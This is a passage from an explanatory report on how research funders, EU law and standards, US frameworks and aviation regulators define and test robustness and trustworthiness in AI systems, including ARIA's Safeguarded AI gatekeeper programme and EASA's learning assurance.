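The European Commission put both properties into the title of a 2021 call under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The text of the call, CORDIS's *Verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency for Trustworthy AI*, required each proposal to focus on one of five areas:

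1. New methods of learning, and combinations of learning with explicit reasoning.
2. Transparency, including explanations of a system's behaviour.
3. "Greener" AI that needs less data and energy.
4. AI on small devices close to the sensors.
5. AI in large communities of people and machines, where one system's actions affect many others.

Verification and robustness are not among them. The body of the call mentions robustness once, alongside accuracy and autonomy, as an example of technical performance in a list of things that make AI more transparent. The word "robust" appears once more, in a list of desirable qualities in the first research area. The Commission never says which conditions should vary, by how much, or how well a system should still perform.

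The closest thing to a measurable requirement is that expected levels of performance should be "guaranteed/verifiable" and come with "corresponding confidence levels". A confidence level expresses how sure people can be of a claim, such as 95 percent confidence that a robot detects at least 99 of every 100 pedestrians in rain. That would be a good form for a requirement. But a guarantee differs from a verifiable claim, and because the phrase joins them with a slash, researchers have to decide which to provide. A mathematical guarantee would cover every case within its assumptions, whereas a claim can be verifiable because somebody can test it on a sample.

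The area on new methods of learning also includes work on guarantees of function and performance, so a team that wanted to prove such guarantees could apply. But a team could equally choose to work on energy efficiency. The three goals in the title can conflict, since extra checks and monitors usually use computing power, and the call has no rule for trading the goals off.

Projects had to show progress through indicators, demonstrators and benchmarks, but the Commission let them choose which ones. It also expected them to reach technology readiness level 4 or 5 on a nine-level scale. Level 4 means a technology has been validated in a laboratory, and level 5 means it has been validated in conditions resembling its intended use. The scale measures how mature a technology is, so a vision system can reach level 5 with no stated limit on how often it fails in fog.

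CORDIS's *AI for human empowerment*, a 2022 call on cooperation between people and AI, reuses much of the wording. The Commission again wanted guaranteed or verifiable performance, with confidence levels, and again set readiness level 4 or 5 as the goal. One of the call's two research objectives, on support for human decisions, lists accuracy and robustness as key. It also asks for ways to assess the quality of joint decisions by people and AI, which is a more concrete thing to validate. But the call also aims to improve perceived trust, and people can trust a system that isn't trustworthy.

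By 2026 the EU was funding a broad collection of projects under the name of trustworthy AI. HaDEA's *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026), from the agency that manages many of the EU's digital research grants, introduces six of them:

- AIXPERT is building a platform of cooperating AI agents to make different AI models explainable and accountable.
- EXTRA-BRAIN develops neural networks that work more like brains and learn from few examples, with perception in autonomous robots as one test.
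- FAITH is creating a framework for assessing trustworthiness, with trials in seven sectors including robotics and transport.
- HumAIne works on collaboration between people and AI in changing environments.
- TRUMAN develops protection against attacks on security, privacy and fairness.
- TURING builds AI models that respect the laws of physics, for uses such as weather forecasting and nuclear energy.

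FAITH comes closest to providing the missing measurement, because assessment is its main product and its two-stage evaluation is meant to carry lessons from one sector to another. TRUMAN has something clearer to test, since researchers can attack a protected system and an unprotected one and compare the results. HaDEA's short descriptions of the six projects give no common scale for comparing them. The projects prepared for a joint workshop on robust and trustworthy AI with the phrase "not one-size-fits-all" in its title.

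### From power grids to security software

ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, took a more mathematical approach. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan for the programme, started from a weakness in the usual tests of AI models. Developers give a model a finite list of questions and estimate how often it answers unsafely. A bad result reveals a problem, but a good one says little about questions that aren't on the list. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted a stronger statement:

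For every condition C in a stated set, the probability that the system behaves unsafely in C is at most p.

The set may contain infinitely many conditions. For the delivery robot, it could include every combination of rainfall, light and pedestrian speed within given ranges. Someone then has to prove this statement, which combines a robustness requirement (the list of what may vary) with a safety threshold.

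Dalrymple also gave an example of how to define harm, in which the probability that the system harms somebody who would have been unharmed had it done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000. An accident that would have happened anyway would therefore not count against a power-grid controller. The limit means little without a time period. If it applied to each hour of continuous operation, a system at the limit would more likely than not harm somebody within a year.

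To produce such proofs, Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper", which works in three steps:

1. AI models help human experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, and a safety specification that refers to it. People audit both.
2. A training process adapts a powerful AI model into a controller that is easy to verify.
3. Another AI model searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification, and a small, formally verified program checks the proof.

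The operator deploys the controller only if the proof passes. People don't have to trust the AI that found the proof, because the checker will reject an invalid proof, but they do have to trust the model of the world. Dalrymple therefore wanted the system to compare incoming data with the model while it runs.

The plan was unusually clear about what would count as success. Each of its three parts was meant to disprove a sceptical claim:

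- Tools for writing models and specifications would answer the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world.
- Machine-learning research would answer the claim that provably safe AI could not compete economically. A learned controller would have to beat uncertified alternatives, in simulation, on both performance and resilience.
- Applications would answer the claim that nobody would use such systems, by putting one into real operation.

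Dalrymple also preferred applications that were easy to assess, such as electricity grids and telecommunications networks. Scientists should already understand the field, events in it should be reasonably predictable, and an existing method should provide a baseline. These criteria made sense for a first attempt, but they excluded the kind of uncertainty that makes a crowded pavement difficult for autonomous systems.

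Nine teams across Britain began work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of them, SAILS, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains operate. ARIA planned to give a single organisation £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's budget, for the machine-learning part. Bids were due by 1 October 2025.

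ARIA cancelled that grant before choosing a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from November, Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that AI companies would soon develop most of the necessary abilities anyway, and that ARIA would probably have rejected all the bids. ARIA moved the money to the verification tools instead and widened them to cover software, hardware and systems of several AI agents.

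ARIA then dropped the second phase of applications to physical systems, while letting existing projects finish. Faster progress in AI only partly explains this, since better models should also make it easier to build safe controllers for power grids. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, gives a further reason. The original plan relied on developers not making dangerous AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that this hope had proved false. A gatekeeper protects people only if whoever runs the AI agrees to use it. Once anyone can obtain a powerful model, protecting the systems it could be used to attack becomes more urgent.

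Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that an early international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely. He instead wants to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Dalrymple had also argued in the November interview that information technology gives faster feedback, which matters if AI will soon change society. ARIA still hopes to extend the methods to energy, transport and medical devices, but the programme ends in late 2027.

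By August 2026 ARIA had funded 22 theory projects and listed 15 of them as active. One of these, ULTIMATE, is a framework for modelling and verifying systems that behave partly at random. Its leader, Radu Calinescu of the University of York, also led the resilience node in UKRI's programme, so some of the same research has continued under a different funder and name.

ARIA put £20 million into new cybersecurity work. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), invites teams to build important security software and prove its main security properties with the help of AI. Such proofs used to take a great deal of labour. Verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years.

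Each team works in eight-week cycles. It spends six weeks building and verifying a component, a separate "red team" spends one week trying to break it, and the last week is for studying the red team's report and choosing the next target. The red team can see the work throughout, and no organisation may serve on both sides. Outside attacks matter because a valid proof covers only what the specification includes. ARIA also makes teams publish their specifications and proofs so that others can look for gaps.

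This call describes success in more detail than the other three programmes do. ARIA judges whether the specification is precise and complete, whether the assumed attacker is realistic, how strong the proven claim is, which assumptions remain, and how well the software survives the red team. It also considers whether anyone is likely to adopt the result. These criteria still require judgement and have no pass mark, but an assessor can support each judgement with evidence. ARIA refuses projects whose claims of assurance are vague or inflated.

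By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight projects, on subjects such as containing AI agents and protecting code on Android phones. It is still accepting proposals.

As ARIA's own argument shows, security software is easier to verify than a driverless car. Engineers can in principle describe everything a program may do when it receives data over a network and then prove that it does nothing else, but nobody can comparably describe everything that may happen on a street. Even in cybersecurity, by the call's estimate, only 30 to 40 percent of the cost of attacks comes from the kind that such proofs could prevent. The rest involves methods such as tricking employees or tampering with suppliers. ARIA's change of direction gave the programme a problem with clearer tests, but it also removed the large demonstration that Dalrymple had planned for the original claim that people can specify and prove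 safety in a complex physical setting.

### Did naming a property produce a way to measure it?

When funders named a property, they attracted money and researchers to it, but they did not necessarily get a way to measure it. UKRI named verifiability and got better notations for checking systems. The Commission put verifiable robustness in a title and left the projects to set the indicators. Measurement advanced further where a funder also specified a test, as DARPA did with its vehicles and ARIA with its red team. Even these tests do not yet give the probability that a particular autonomous machine will cause harm in the conditions where people will use it, which is the number a regulator would most like to have.

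Funders have good reasons to keep their wording broad. DARPA explained that it chose a general definition of learned components so that researchers would create tools for many kinds of machine learning. A definition based on the networks popular in 2017 might have become outdated. Ammann similarly argues that committing to one mathematical language too early would limit the systems that researchers could describe. In its revised plan, ARIA also expects to adjust its ambitions regularly, because nobody can predict how much AI will be able to prove a year from now.

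Broad wording can also help researchers notice what a narrow metric would miss. If UKRI had defined trustworthiness as a collision rate, its researchers would have had less reason to ask who is accountable for an accident, or how a car should behave in a market square. Rosemberg and colleagues found that letting programmes manage themselves helped them adapt to the COVID-19 pandemic and to users' changing needs. That finding supports flexible funding in general, but it doesn't show that vague technical requirements lead to better assurance.

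A funder can define a property broadly and still set a specific test. DARPA and ARIA both did this by letting researchers choose their methods but requiring them to test their work on a vehicle or against an attacker. If the funder leaves the test open as well, results become hard to combine. Rosemberg and colleagues had this problem because the evaluations of individual programmes did not consistently address the questions they needed to answer about the whole fund. They suggested that UKRI make a common set of questions a condition of funding. Funders of robustness research could similarly require every project on, say, pedestrian detection to report results for the same ranges of rain, darkness and sensor damage, along with whatever else it chooses to measure.

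## What do general AI laws and frameworks require?

When the European Commission put "verifiable robustness" in the title of a funding call, researchers could decide what it meant, but companies need to know more precisely what a law requires because authorities can fine them for breaking it. In EU policy, robustness first appeared in non-binding ethics guidelines and became a legal duty in the AI Act of 2024. Committees of engineers then had to make this duty testable, and they were still working on it in December 2026.

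### From a guideline to a legal duty

The Commission's expert group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. In the group's view, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical, and both technically and socially robust. The group turned these aims into seven requirements. One is "technical robustness and safety", and the others concern human oversight, privacy, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the wellbeing of society and the environment.

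Technical robustness in the guidelines covers resistance to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, and reliable and reproducible results. Systems should behave as intended even when their surroundings change or someone deliberately interferes with them. For the delivery robot, the problems to address would include a hacked camera, a missed pedestrian and a software crash. The group attached a list of questions for developers' self-assessment but set no pass mark, and following the guidelines was voluntary.

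The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, made some of this compulsory for "high-risk" systems. These are systems that could significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as AI that controls critical infrastructure or screens job applicants. Article 15 treats accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as three separate properties, so robustness has a narrower meaning than in the guidelines. If the article applied to the delivery robot, its maker would have four main duties:

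1. Accuracy: state in the instructions for use how accurate the robot is and which metric the figure refers to, such as the share of pedestrians it detects at ten metres.
2. Robustness: make the robot "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside it or in its surroundings. Backup systems and fail-safe plans are acceptable ways of doing this.
3. Feedback loops: if the robot keeps learning after its sale, limit the risk that its own biased outputs distort what it learns from next. For example, a robot that avoids a street after a few false alarms collects no more images there, so it never learns that the alarms were false.
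4. Cybersecurity: protect the robot against outsiders who try to change its behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes defences against tampering with the training data and against inputs designed to fool the model.

### What "appropriate" leaves open

Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Other articles slightly narrow what counts as appropriate. Providers, the companies that put a system on the market under their own name, must take account of its intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and test it against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined beforehand.

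The law therefore requires a threshold but lets the provider choose it. One robot maker might aim to detect 99 percent of pedestrians in heavy rain and another 99.99 percent, and both could argue that their figure was appropriate, though the first robot would miss 100 times as many people. The Act also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which would help inspectors compare the two robots but wouldn't determine which score is good enough.

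Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, compared the terms in Article 15 with their use in machine-learning research. Researchers use "robustness" for withstanding both natural changes, such as fog, and deliberate attacks. The Act puts natural changes under robustness and attacks under cybersecurity. Mud on a road sign is thus a robustness problem, while a sticker designed to fool the camera is a cybersecurity problem, even if the network makes the same mistake in both cases. A company that reports only its results against artificial attacks has given little evidence of robustness in the legal sense.

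Nolte and colleagues also point out that the Act regulates whole AI systems, while most research measures single models. A robot may be safe even though its camera network misses some pedestrians, if a laser scanner detects them, and it may be dangerous despite a very accurate network if its brakes are weak. Evidence about a model therefore cannot show compliance with Article 15 without an argument about the rest of the machine.

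### How a standard creates a presumption of compliance

The EU's usual way of filling such gaps dates from 1985. Since then, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the EU's ombudsman, product laws have stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards. For the AI Act this works in four steps:

1. The Commission requests standards. It sent its first request in 2023 and an amended version in 2025, covering subjects that include risk management, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and quality management.
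2. A joint committee of two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, writes the drafts. National standards bodies then comment on each draft in a stage called the enquiry.
3. The Commission checks whether the finished standard meets the law and the request.
4. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

After the citation, the law presumes that a system which complies with the standard also meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. According to guidance from the European Commission, public authorities must then show that the system does not comply. An inspector could still challenge a robot whose maker had followed the standard, but would need evidence that the robot broke the law. Companies may demonstrate compliance in another way, but they then lose the presumption.

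Following a standard creates a presumption of conformity only for the requirements that the standard covers. For example, a company that follows a standard on record-keeping gains no presumption that its robot meets the Act's accuracy requirements. Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act.

### Four standards in December 2026

The first standard to complete all four steps was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Irish law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that the standard gives a presumption of compliance with Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. This legal effect is more modest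 than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests when it announces that the standard "changes everything".

Such a system is a company's procedures for designing, checking, changing and monitoring its products. The October 2025 draft in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) has clauses on verification and validation, changes to AI systems, and monitoring after sale. These are useful, since a procedure for managing changes might have caught the deadlock on Deep Space 1. However, a company can have excellent procedures and still set a poor target for detecting pedestrians.

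CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18228 released for comment in May, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Providers must identify hazards, estimate and reduce the risks, and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They need objective criteria for this judgement, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two companies selling identical robots could therefore accept different injury rates, provided each had established its criteria through the required process.

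The draft also defines the state of the art as what people in the field currently accept as good practice, which doesn't necessarily include the latest research. This helps to interpret "appropriate", since a robot maker would not have to adopt an experimental proof method just because a laboratory showed it worked. But accepted good practice is hard to identify in a field as young as pedestrian detection by delivery robots.

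The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, supports the part of Article 15 on attacks. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, the draft's catalogue entry and sample text, it has been at the enquiry stage since 7 May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. The draft sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each type of attack. It also sets testing requirements, including red-team attacks, assumptions about what the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria.

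Of the four documents, this one comes closest to setting a test that a system can fail, but it still leaves much to judgement. Its drafters acknowledge that no measure can remove every risk. They aim for a level of security suited to the system's purpose and surroundings, so a single numerical threshold for all systems would not fit their approach. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in its documentation.

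Progress on robustness has been the most confusing. The committee originally planned to cover it with accuracy in prEN 18229-2, the second part of a "trustworthiness framework". A comment period on that version closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards body. The committee has since divided up the framework. Part 1 was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight, but CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists it as "Logging" alone, at enquiry since 28 May. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, from an EU-funded project that supports standards experts, lists transparency as part 2 and accuracy as part 4.

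The catalogues don't fully agree. DIN, the German standards body, has a draft of part 2. Its *AI trustworthiness framework* titles the draft "Accuracy and robustness" but describes it as being about transparency. DIN also records that work on part 4 began on 4 August 2026. Neither of the new titles includes robustness, although the Commission's request treats it as a separate subject.

| Standard | Subject | Stage in December 2026 | Does it set a threshold? |
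|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal; presumption for Article 17 | No, it governs the company's procedures |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, sent out for comment in May 2026 | No, providers set their own criteria for acceptable risk |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, publication planned for January 2027 | It has acceptance criteria for tests, but aims for a level that depends on the system |
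| prEN 18229-2 | Originally accuracy and robustness | Draft, apparently now on transparency; accuracy moved to part 4 | No standard on accuracy or robustness is in force |

The missing numbers are partly deliberate. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, advised that general standards might not be able to set accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. The Act covers exam marking, medical scanners and machinery, and no single error rate could suit all three. The brief recommended that standards instead require providers to show that the metrics and thresholds they chose were appropriate and effective. For robustness, it recommended that standards specify the conditions under which providers carry out their tests.

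That would already improve on "appropriate". If every maker of delivery robots had to test in the same ranges of rain and darkness, customers could compare the results even without a pass mark. The brief also mentions more specific standards for types of systems such as computer vision, and a threshold for detecting pedestrians would be easier to agree on in those standards. International standards bodies are also working on methods, including a draft on statistical assessment of neural networks, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025).

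### The postponement of July 2026

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, but the standards were not ready. According to the Joint Research Centre, the committees had struggled to agree even on the scope of new standards. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. In October 2025 the standards organisations adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures to speed up the work.

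The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation of 8 July 2026, then changed the dates. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, policing and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. According to the preamble, compliance had become a heavier burden than expected, partly because the standards were delayed and member states were slow to set up their supervisory authorities and systems for assessing products.

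The Commission first proposed starting the duties once the standards and other support were available, and by these dates at the latest. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published by the law firm guide The Legal 500, therefore warns companies not to count on another extension.

The new timetable leaves little time for standards on accuracy and robustness. EN 18286 took about a year to go from enquiry draft in October 2025 to citation in October 2026. At that pace, an accuracy standard would have to reach the enquiry stage by about the end of 2026 to be cited before the first duties begin, but work on the accuracy part started only in August. If the standard is late, Article 15 will still apply, but providers will have to justify their own interpretation of "appropriate" without a presumption of conformity.

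High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date generally come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. A company could therefore keep using a system that went on the market in 2027 for years with no evidence that it meets Article 15, even if the system's surroundings changed.

### Cars, aircraft and safety components

Article 15 does not apply directly to driverless cars or aircraft. The Act applies its high-risk requirements directly to some products that have their own EU safety laws, such as toys, radio equipment and medical devices, and manufacturers can build these requirements into their existing compliance work. For cars, civil aviation and railways, Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains, the Act relies on the sector's own legislation to bring in requirements for AI.

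Specialised authorities already approve vehicles and aircraft under detailed technical rules, which a second set of requirements could duplicate or contradict. Lawmakers instead told the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new AI rules for these sectors. Article 15 can therefore influence the rules for a robot taxi, but road regulators decide what evidence its maker must provide.

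The July 2026 regulation takes this approach further. Where another product law gives equivalent protection, the Commission may now limit the corresponding duties under the AI Act. The regulation also amends the EU's aviation and machinery laws, which matter for drones and many robots.

It also narrows the definition of a safety component, one of the main ways AI in a product becomes high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or automation. A network meant to stop the delivery robot hitting people would qualify, but software that only chooses the quickest route would not. This makes sense if the choice of route has no influence on collisions. It is less convincing if the software sends the robot through a crowded school gate, because the software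 then creates a risk even though its provider gave it no safety purpose.

### Two American documents

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 15. Its best-known general document is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. Companies use it voluntarily. It lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI:

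- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST treats validity and reliability as the foundation for the other characteristics and includes robustness under them. It defines robustness as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances". This is more realistic than the ISO/IEC phrase "under any circumstances", but someone still has to specify the circumstances. The framework partly addresses this by asking organisations to document the limits beyond which their results may not hold. The delivery robot's makers, for example, might record that they never tested it on snow.

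NIST also asks organisations to check that a system can fail safely and that the remaining risk is within their tolerance, but it explicitly does not prescribe a tolerance. It asks them to weigh the characteristics against one another, since making a system more private, for example, can make it less accurate. An organisation can therefore follow the framework and reach almost any conclusion about whether to deploy a system, as long as it has considered the risks.

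In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These changes would affect what the framework says about social harms much more than what it says about validity, reliability or safety.

The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is much narrower and stricter. The department first issued it in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. OpenAI's published account of its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon still cited that version. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

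Before the armed services field such a weapon, its hardware and software must go through rigorous verification and validation, and testers must try it under realistic conditions. The tests have to show that it works as expected against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. If it cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it has to stop or request further instructions from an operator. Senior officials review most new systems of this kind before formal development and again before fielding.

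The directive also requires engineers to verify and test any modification made after operational testing, including by re-running earlier software tests to make sure that critical safety features still work. If the weapon's software can enter a new operating state, that state must be tested too. The AI Act's general requirement of consistent performance is less specific.

However, the directive sets no numerical limit on failures either. It asks for systems robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failure, and leaves testers and reviewers to judge what is robust enough. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The waiver therefore applies when commanders are most tempted to skip the evidence, as happened in Iraq and Afghanistan.

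The directive is stricter mainly because the government is both customer and regulator. The Defense Department can refuse to field its own weapon until somebody has tested it, and can set a test programme for each system. The AI Act has to work for thousands of products that the authorities may never examine individually, and providers assess many of these themselves.

### Is a system with acceptable risk trustworthy?

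Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, argue that the EU takes a simplistic view of trust by conflating trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The Act, whose stated aims include promoting trustworthy AI, sorts systems by risk and allows high-risk systems onto the market once their remaining risks are acceptable. Laux and colleagues reviewed research on trust in public institutions and their use of AI, and concluded that it was uncertain whether the Act would create trust among citizens.

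Their evidence comes largely from the public sector, where people often cannot choose whether to deal with an AI system. Someone whose benefit claim goes through an algorithm may care as much about being heard as about the error rate, while trust in a delivery robot may depend more on whether it hits anybody. But the objection applies to robots too, because an acceptable risk has to be acceptable to someone. Under the draft standard on risk management, the provider sets the criteria for acceptable risk, although pedestrians bear much of that risk. If trustworthiness means meeting stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, as ISO and IEC define it, assessors cannot establish that a robot is trustworthy without finding out what pedestrians expect.

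The usual argument is that laws should set goals and leave the methods to technical standards. Parliaments are badly placed to choose test procedures for neural networks, and any procedure they wrote into law in 2024 might already be out of date. Standards are much easier to revise than laws. The EU has regulated products this way for four decades. For example, a lift maker that follows the relevant standards doesn't have to work out for itself what the law means by a safe lift.

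This reply is convincing for questions of method, such as how to simulate rain or how many images a test needs. It is weaker for deciding how many missed pedestrians are too many, because the answer is part of the goal. Lawmakers left that question to the standards organisations by using the word "appropriate", and the risk management draft leaves it to the provider. The process constrains the provider's answer, but the provider still chooses the threshold and benefits if it is lenient.

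It therefore also matters who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public could not find out whom the experts represented. The Commission replied that it monitors the process and reviews the results, but that the standards organisations are responsible for drafting the technical content. In a decision of 25 November 2026, the ombudsman found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She nevertheless asked the Commission for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published two days later.

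Disclosure could make up for some of the missing thresholds. Article 15 already obliges providers to declare their accuracy levels and metrics, so a city council choosing between two delivery robots could ask for both sets of instructions and compare the figures. But if one maker counts a pedestrian as detected at ten metres in daylight and the other at five metres in any light, the council can't tell which robot is safer. It needs a shared way of measuring accuracy, and the committee began a separate project on a standard for this in August 2026.

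## How do road and aviation regulators decide that a system is safe enough?

The EU's AI Act leaves cars and aircraft to the authorities that already approve them. Aviation authorities set a maximum rate for catastrophic failures and use it to determine how carefully engineers must develop each part. Road authorities have no such tradition. Under their newest rules, the manufacturer explains why its vehicle is safe and an assessor judges the explanation. Both approaches are difficult to apply to learned components.

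### One catastrophe in a billion hours

Certification rules for large passenger aircraft in Europe and the United States require catastrophic failures, which would usually destroy the aircraft and kill many people, to be "extremely improbable". Official guidance interprets this as no more than about one in a billion flight hours for each kind of catastrophic failure. The rules also require that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely that fault is.

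The guidance also explains where the one-in-a-billion figure came from. Records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. The regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, so they limited serious accidents from all system failures together to one per ten million flight hours. But engineers can't check an aircraft against that total until they have analysed all its systems. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, a figure they admitted was arbitrary, and divided the total equally among them, which allows each one failure per billion flight hours.

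Less serious failures may happen more often, and the software behind them needs less scrutiny.

| Worst effect of a failure | Maximum rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives the developers must meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: a few serious injuries or deaths, or a crew near its limits | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
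| Major: much heavier workload, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor: slight extra work or inconvenience | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |

Engineers can design hardware to such rates because they know how often parts fail. If two independent pumps each fail about once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Software doesn't wear out but fails because it contains a mistake, and an identical backup copy makes the same mistake at the same moment. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software that the industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published in 2011, therefore assigns software no failure rate. Instead, it bases the software's level on the consequences of a failure, and the level determines how much work the developers must do and how much of it other people must check. The one-in-a-billion target applies to software only through this rigour, and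 no practicable amount of flying could directly confirm that the software meets it.

Much of the work consists of tracing code and tests to requirements. For example, software that lets a pilot reverse the engines' thrust after landing must do so only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. Developers break this requirement into more detailed ones, write code for each, and record the links so that every requirement can be traced to code and every piece of code to a requirement. They write tests from the requirements and then measure which code the tests ran. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Here that takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the lever pulled and one with only the wheels on the ground. If the tests never run some of the code, the developers have missed a requirement or a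 test, or the program does something that no requirement calls for.

This method does not work for a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image. The code that runs the network is short, since it mostly multiplies and adds, and developers can trace it easily. A single test image runs almost every line, so measuring coverage gives them no useful information. The network's behavior depends on millions of numbers set during training, none of which corresponds to a requirement. Developers cannot identify the numbers that handle runways in rain, or find an unwanted function by looking for code without a requirement.

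### EASA's "learning assurance"

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, worked on this problem with Daedalean, a Swiss company that developed camera systems for landing. EASA's answer, first published as guidance in 2021, is to trace the data and the training to the requirements, since nobody can trace the trained network itself. The agency calls this learning assurance. For the runway detector, it would go roughly like this:

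1. Engineers write down what the network must do and in what conditions, for example how far away it must find the runway, in what light and visibility, at what angles of approach, and how often it may miss.
2. They collect and label images, and show that the images cover all of those conditions in realistic proportions. They set some images aside for the final test and keep them from the people who train the network.
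3. They choose and document the type of network, the training method and the targets for performance.
4. They train the network and test it on the images it has never seen. They also estimate how much worse it might do on new images in service, and check that small changes to an image cause only small changes in the answer.
5. They convert the trained network to run on the aircraft's computer. Conversion often involves rounding numbers or removing parts to save time, so they have to show that it has not changed the behaviour too much. DO-178C still applies to this code.
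6. They repeat the tests on the real computer, and then in the whole landing system.
7. People who did not do the work go back over the data and the training, and confirm that each requirement from the start has evidence behind it.

Requiring engineers to state the range of operating conditions before they collect any data addresses robustness better than most of the general rules do. An inspector can then check whether the data include, for example, images of low sun on a wet runway.

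Learning assurance is only weakly linked to the one-in-a-billion target. At Level A, authorities accept DO-178C's rigour in place of a failure rate after decades of experience with conventional code. They have no such experience with learning assurance, and a test set of any practical size is far too small to show such a low rate. EASA therefore combines learning assurance with other measures, including explanations of the network's output and extra protection where some doubt remains. One such protection is a conventional monitor that rejects a runway position if it conflicts with satellite navigation. The first two issues of the guidance also covered only networks that stop learning before approval, and only uses in which AI assists or works alongside a person.

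EASA began turning the guidance into rules with notice NPA 2025-07, dated 10 November 2025 in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*. The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which EASA presents as a response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Such notices are not binding until the agency adopts a final decision. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the agency wants to allow "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas" and planned a second notice for 2026 to carry the general framework into the rules for each field. EASA's list of those rules includes the regulations on pilots, air traffic controllers, aerodromes and drone traffic services. The agency also put a third issue of its guidance out for comment until 12 August 2026, after which it expected a phase of consolidation.

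Manufacturers also need a standard for learned components comparable to DO-178C, which covers ordinary code. EUROCAE and SAE International have been developing one, designated ED-324/ARP6983, since 2019. It was still a draft when EASA published its notice.

### Drones, where robustness includes the proof

A drone has nobody aboard, so the danger depends mostly on where it flies. JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, devised a method called SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment) for flights too risky for the general drone rules but not risky enough to justify certifying the drone like an airliner. European authorities use it to decide which flights to authorise.

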